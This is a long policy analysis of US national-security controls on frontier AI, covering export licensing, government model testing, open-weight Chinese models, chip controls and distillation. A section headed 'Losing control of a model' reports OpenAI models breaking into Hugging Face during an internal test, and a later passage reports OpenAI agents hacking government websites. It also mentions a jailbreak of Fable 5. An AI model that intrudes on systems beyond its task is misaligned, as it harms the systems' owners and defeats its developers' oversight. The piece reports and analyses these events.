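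A person familiar with the bureau's operations denied that closer supervision had caused a backlog, and attributed the fall in licences processed partly to a 43-day government shutdown and partly to a 15% drop in applications. The shutdown would have slowed decisions, but fewer applications should have shortened the queue.

A larger budget would help BIS catch more smugglers but might not speed up its licence decisions much. BIS has asked Congress for $450 million for fiscal year 2027, up from $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his July testimony to a House committee, Kessler (2026) said the enforcement unit would grow from 299 positions to 669. The unit that handles licences would get 38 more engineers and technical experts, partly to support enforcement.

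Staff shortages don't explain every delay. BIS added no company to the Entity List between 9 October 2025 and mid-November 2026, the first year-long gap since 2008, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. Warren's letter cites a Reuters report that officials had held off on listing more than 100 companies already flagged as security risks. If that is right, BIS had done much of the work and its superiors chose not to act.

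### The testers

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is tiny by comparison. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates its 2026 funding at about $15 million: $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year loan. IFP also estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in salary and overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people if CAISI bought no computing power. IFP thinks the centre needs $84 million a year for the work the administration has assigned it.

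Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The published safety reports on GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, so this is only weak evidence about the quality of its work.

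The administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). But CAISI lacks influence as well as money. Transformer reported that its head received a briefing on what Anthropic's models could do and that his staff seem to have tested them days before the June shutdown, yet the results seem to have had little effect on the decision.

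By October the administration had renamed the unit the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that the administration planned to move three of the unit's senior officials to the White House. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the unit still had no permanent director in November. Working closer to the president's advisers might give the testers more influence, but it would also make it harder for them to publish findings the White House disliked.

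The NSA, which leads the new review scheme, has far more people than CAISI but keeps its staffing secret, so outsiders can't judge how many models it could examine at once.

### Whether government can keep pace with AI

The federal government can stop an AI model quickly, despite the common view that AI moves too fast for government. Fable 5 went offline less than five hours after Commerce's letter arrived and less than two days after Amazon's chief executive first raised the problem. Few companies could have made a decision of that size much faster.

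Officials have done far worse at setting a standard that lasts. Biden's reporting order lasted 15 months, and the Diffusion Rule lasted four months before Commerce stopped enforcing it. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, effective immediately. China responded within days by restricting rare-earth exports. About six weeks after issuing the rule, BIS suspended it for a year. Career staff had reportedly warned Kessler that the rule would be hard to implement, though the person familiar with the bureau disputes this.

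The evidence is mixed on whether measures written slowly last longer than those written in haste. The Diffusion Rule was long, detailed and public, but a new administration dropped it anyway. Congress passed the TikTok law and the Supreme Court upheld it, but Trump then ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it and kept extending that order for a year.

The most durable AI controls so far, the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, began as an interim final rule that BIS issued in October 2022. The basic restrictions have survived a change of president, although officials have repeatedly changed the limits and bargained over particular chips. Both parties wanted to slow China's military, and engineers can measure a chip's processing power in an afternoon. How long a rule lasts seems to depend less on how long officials spend writing it than on whether their successors share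 its aim and whether anyone can measure what it controls.

For frontier models, the two parties still disagree about how far to restrain American developers, and there is no accepted test yet for when a model is too dangerous to release. The NSA's hacking benchmarks come closest to such a test, and officials finished the framework around them in two months. But the benchmarks cover only one kind of danger, and because they are classified, developers can't use them to plan a release. More than three years after Biden's order, the federal government has no public standard that a company could use to determine in advance whether it may release its next model.

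## Does national-security regulation make AI safer, and what does it cost?

The main safety argument for these powers is that they can delay criminals' access to dangerous models. If banks and hospitals get a model that is good at hacking six months before criminals do, they can use that time to find and fix security flaws in their own systems. The main objection is that attackers can use models no American agency controls, especially open-weight models, which anyone can download.

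### Misuse and the models Washington cannot switch off

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this delay in July 2026. AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025.

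Once an open model catches up, most safeguards stop working. The developer cannot monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and anyone with the weights can often train away its refusals. Attackers hardly need to retrain GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model declined most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused in ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. The nonprofit SaferAI got no refusals on its hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

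Tests published in July suggest that Uren (2026) was premature in arguing a month earlier, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that such models had made it pointless to restrict Anthropic's. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a stronger Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Researchers gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. Against a simulated company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It did finish the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

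Open models kept improving. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by October GLM-5.3 could exploit the delay between Firefox's security fixes becoming public and reaching users. It turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

Restricting the strongest models therefore denies attackers something, though only for some months. That argument is weaker for Fable 5, because the jailbreak exposed abilities that an older Chinese model already had. Any benefit from restricting Fable 5 would have been short-lived anyway. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on a general index of ability. By its figures, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken Fable 5 by the time Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November. On 1 December Amazon, whose researchers had found the Fable 5 jailbreak, published the weights of Ergo, a model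 that matched Fable 5's June score. These scores measure general ability, not hacking, so neither model is necessarily as useful to an attacker as Fable 5 without its safeguards.

A delay also helps only if defenders can use it. For two weeks in June, Commerce kept Mythos 5 from everyone, including its approved security partners, so defenders lost some of the time the restriction was meant to give them. There is no public evidence that the order prevented an attack or that it led attackers to switch to Chinese models.

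### Losing control of a model

These powers mostly govern who may use a model, but a model can also act against its developer's wishes. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in an internal test with no foreign customers, so a limit on foreign access would not have stopped them.

The NSA's hacking benchmarks are more relevant, because a model needs some hacking skill to escape from a secure system. But they measure what a model can do when asked, so they don't show what it would do unprompted. The NSA's review also comes shortly before release, when the developer may already have used the model internally for months. Semafor doubts that any company, nonprofit or agency can rule out a future loss of control. That is a good reason to distrust a certificate of safety, but a review that caught some dangerous behaviour would still be useful.

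Controls on China might improve safety indirectly. Amodei argued in his September essay that American developers can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese ones, so he wants chip controls and measures against copying to lengthen the lead. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how long a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of development. Federal policy so far supports this fear, since American companies have kept their lead throughout and the government has still set no limit on how fast they may develop AI. The delays so far were the companies' own decisions. OpenAI temporarily paused training of its most advanced models, and Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's training.

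Security officials are also unlikely to restrain the government's own use of AI. The Pentagon used a security power against a supplier that wanted limits on autonomous weapons. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained to the Associated Press (*Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety*, 2026) that talk of human extinction was drawing attention away from present dangers, including military systems that already help to kill people. She was talking about the companies' warnings, but her complaint applies at least as well to the Pentagon.

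### Expertise and public knowledge

The NSA's expertise in hacking comes at a price, because outsiders learn nothing from its secret tests.

CAISI's reports on Chinese models show how publication lets outsiders check an assessment. CAISI released its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, although the White House had told it in June to stop publishing assessments. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI gives margins of error and explains which version of the model it ran, on what chips and with which safeguards, so another laboratory could repeat much of the work. The joint report on Kimi K3 warns that its overall hacking estimate rests on a single benchmark. The government has published nothing comparable on an American model that it reviewed before release, so there is more official evidence about a Chinese model's safeguards than about whether the NSA tested GPT-5.6 and what it found.

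Independent researchers also find things that companies and officials miss or do not announce. In September the evaluation lab Transluce revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites. Conrad Stosz, a former CAISI leader now at Transluce, told the Associated Press that companies were proposing to choose their own evaluators instead of asking for more oversight from CAISI. He also questioned whether evaluators placed inside a company could stay independent. Andrew Strait, who recently left AISI, said that AI has no universal testing standards like those for aviation or restaurants. Secret testing makes such standards harder to develop, because researchers cannot compare methods they have not seen.

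The need to keep unrepaired flaws secret justifies withholding parts of a report, but not whether a model passed.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Both sides of the argument over regulation appeal to the American lead over China in AI, so it matters how researchers measure it. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones are often used to estimate how far China trails the United States.

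CAISI uses *item response theory*, a method from school testing, to jointly estimate the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model from which models solve which tasks. On its scale, a model's odds of solving a task rise tenfold with every 400 points. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91% chance. CAISI then finds the American model with the nearest score and compares release dates.

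Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its own index and averages the lag over several months. Raschka, an AI researcher and author, uses an index from the firm Artificial Analysis and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score. His figure therefore grows daily until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December.

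CAISI's earlier result for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

| Source and date | Open models measured | General ability | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, in Digital Watch, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | – |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best open models since January | 4 months on average | – |
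| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | – | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | – | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 93 days | – |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (American) | 177 days | – |

The choice of test explains some of the spread. Developers can tune a model to do well on published questions, and the questions may leak into its training data. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a public test of software repair, against 90% for the early version of Mythos. On a private test in which models rewrite a program in another language, the scores were 42% and 80%.

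A gap in months can also shrink while the difference in ability grows. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed that K3 was about six months behind, a smaller gap than for earlier Chinese models, but added that "the months are denser now" because progress had sped up. All these comparisons use models that the public can buy. The leading American developers have stronger unreleased models, so their technical lead is probably longer than the table suggests.

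An export licence that took BIS's average of 62 days would use up two-thirds of a 93-day lead in the market. It would shorten the lead in research by much less, because the developer could keep working on its next model while it waited.

### What the chip controls have done

Supporters of chip controls say computing power is what Chinese developers lack most. Qian agrees, and argues that China's plentiful electricity cannot make up for its shortage of advanced chips and memory. According to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Nvidia's Rubin R200 can perform 25 times as many low-precision operations per second as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT. China would need many more chips to match that performance, and more power and networking to run them.

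The most direct evidence comes from a Reuters story in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. A person who knows Moonshot's operations said the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or longer if it loses all the computing power it rents abroad. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot also reportedly dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

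These are forecasts from anonymous sources about a rule that took effect on 19 November. According to the same story, Z.ai had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date. Tom's Hardware connects the delay to scarcer chips, but one of Reuters' sources attributed it partly to American developers' measures against copying. The model was probably running late before the rule existed, though the rule could delay its release into 2027.

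Opponents reply that controls push Chinese companies to learn to manage without American chips, and they have some evidence. Chinese developers design many of their models to run efficiently, partly because they are short of chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. The article cites a set of test jobs that cost an average of $0.04 each on DeepSeek's best model and $2.75 on Fable. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, matches models three or four times its size.

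Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that he expects the US–China gap to widen in the near term, but that the move to domestic chips could eventually leave China less exposed to foreign restrictions. Paul Triolo, a consultant, calls 2027 the critical year for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Both expect the effects to vary by company, because Moonshot and Alibaba depend heavily on data centres abroad, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have already worked with Huawei.

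The controls date from October 2022, and Chinese models are still only months behind. Chips may still matter, because Chinese developers went on renting American chips abroad and smugglers brought others in. There is no reliable public count of the smuggled chips, and the Institute for Progress's estimate that rented chips could supply a quarter of China's AI computing is a forecast. Nobody can say with much confidence how far behind Chinese developers would be if the controls had worked as written. The rule on rented computing may be a better test if BIS enforces it. Moonshot is already looking for capacity in Europe, where the same rule applies.

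### The distillation advisory

Chinese developers can partly make up for missing chips through distillation, which means training on stronger models' answers. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai, of doing this on an "industrial scale". The advisory lists which American models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop reported that the companies allegedly spread millions of requests across many accounts and platforms. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. China rejected the accusations the next day, according to the Associated Press (2026).

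The advisory is a warning and forbids nothing. Distillation is a common technique and not illegal in itself, although American developers ban customers from using it to build competing models. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as standard practice and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific. These details come from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by NDTV as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

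A useful experiment needs little data, as one of the documents shows. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them, producing 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train an Alibaba model further. Commercial efforts are much larger. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation.

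People disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, as saying that theft through distillation was part of the reason. Moonshot denied that distillation accounted for Kimi K3 and credited changes to the model's design. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought distillation could not explain K3 by itself, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*. thezvi wrote that distillation was clearly part of the story but "nothing close to the whole story", noting that K3 is the largest open model yet, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

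K3 came close to the best American models on popular benchmarks but did much worse at hacking and mathematics. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* describes this gap as a possible sign of distillation. This is plausible because American developers block many answers about hacking, so a rival training on their models' answers would collect few on that subject. But Moonshot may simply have trained K3 less on hacking and mathematics.

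The slowdown this autumn is better evidence. As OpenAI and Anthropic got better at blocking distillation, Z.ai and Moonshot reportedly fell behind their plans, which suggests that they had relied on it heavily. The most convincing explanation seems to be Chan's, that copied answers help mainly with the later stages of training, which refine a model for particular tasks, while building a new flagship model depends on computing power. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, predicted that distilled models would lose ground as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The autumn delays fit his prediction, though Moonshot still released K3.1 Pro in November.

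Only the companies' own measures seem to have worked, and these needed no new federal power. But a company blocked from distilling one developer's models can turn to those of a less careful developer. One of Reuters' sources said Moonshot had switched to distilling models from Google and Meta.

### Customers, investors and researchers after June

President Macron of France raised the order against Anthropic's models at a lunch with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI during the G7 summit in June. According to the National Law Review, he warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt the economies that build on American AI and the American companies that sell it.

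The figures on customers' choices are suggestive but don't isolate the order's effect. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can access hundreds of models. In May, its customers used models from the top American and Chinese AI developers about equally. In June, their use of the American models rose by two-thirds and their use of the Chinese models tripled, which raised the Chinese share of the combined total from about half to nearly two-thirds. Hindustan Times cites the US government's unpredictability as one reason customers were adopting Chinese models.

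Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 in June, four days after Fable 5 went offline, and customers were already complaining about prices. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the head of the software company Kong said that open models had surged because the flagship ones were "too expensive". Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, said that cheaper models could do many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the cost. Price probably contributed more than the order, because it affects every query, whereas the order affected two models for 18 days. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, so they may not represent the big companies that buy directly from a developer.

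The volumes also don't show how much money American companies lost. A Linux Foundation report found that closed models took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Those months were before the order, but the figure shows that closed models can earn nearly all the money on a marketplace even when much of the traffic goes to cheap open ones.

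Foreign governments have few alternatives. The United States and China account for about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, according to the National Law Review. Several "sovereign" models are built on Chinese or American ones. The Emirates' K2 Think and Singapore's main national model both use Alibaba's Qwen. A country that downloads Qwen doesn't have to worry that Washington or Beijing will switch off its copy, but it still needs chips to run it, and most of those come from Nvidia. The largest open models need many chips. Moonshot's K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended setup uses 64 or more accelerator chips.

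Anthropic's rising valuation suggests that investors were not frightened off, though it might have risen faster without the government's measures.

The effect on foreign hiring is even less clear, although the June order barred many of Anthropic's own foreign staff from using its newest models. American developers depend heavily on foreign staff. Qian reports that researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. Of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one in 2025. Those figures predate the order, and no comparable count is available for the months since. High pay and plentiful computing power would probably keep most researchers in place after one 18-day restriction, but a standing licence requirement for foreign staff might lead more of them to leave.

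### Restriction and unpredictability

A restriction costs a company the sales it forbids. If the restriction is unpredictable, the company and its customers also lose whatever they had already spent because they believed the sales were legal.

Nvidia's losses from the H20 letter can be roughly divided into those caused by the limit itself and those caused by the lack of advance notice. If BIS had announced a lower limit six months in advance, Nvidia would still have lost its Chinese sales, but it could have avoided much of its $4.5 billion charge by making fewer chips. However, Chinese buyers could have used that time to stock up before the limit took effect.

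Uncertainty about a rule can also stop trade that the rule permits. After the November chip rule, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four South-east Asian countries, although the rule exempts some American buyers there, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Business Times. Nvidia may only have been pausing shipments until it understood the rule.

The restriction on AI models was brief, but it left a lasting cost for companies that now have to plan for another. Mondaq warns foreign businesses that an American model they depend on could become unavailable at short notice. A company can prepare by keeping a second supplier, but it then has to test two models, train staff on both and adapt its software to each. No one has published a total for these costs.

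Anthropic has also changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If it can tell foreigners from Americans, a future order would not have to take a model offline for American customers. Officials might then be more willing to issue such an order, because fewer voters would notice.

### Divided camps

People's views on these powers do not always match their views on regulating AI. David Sacks dismisses calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", yet he defended the order against Fable 5. Vice President JD Vance sits on the president's Super Intelligence Force, but he said that companies asking for regulation struck him as "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. Their position makes sense if the main danger is that a foreign enemy will use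 American AI, but less so if a model might do serious damage without an enemy's help.

Amodei and Representative Ted Lieu, by contrast, want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model but objected to how it stopped Fable 5.

Chinese progress gives opponents of any such power another argument. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, said after K3's release that strong open models could make the government question whether to slow American companies with pre-release reviews. thezvi, who wants AI development to slow down, objects that people use each new Chinese model as a reason to drop precautions. He finds it especially perverse to respond to Chinese progress by selling China more computing power. A 30-day review uses up between a seventh and a third of an American developer's lead over the best open models on the market, depending on which current estimate of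 the lead is right.
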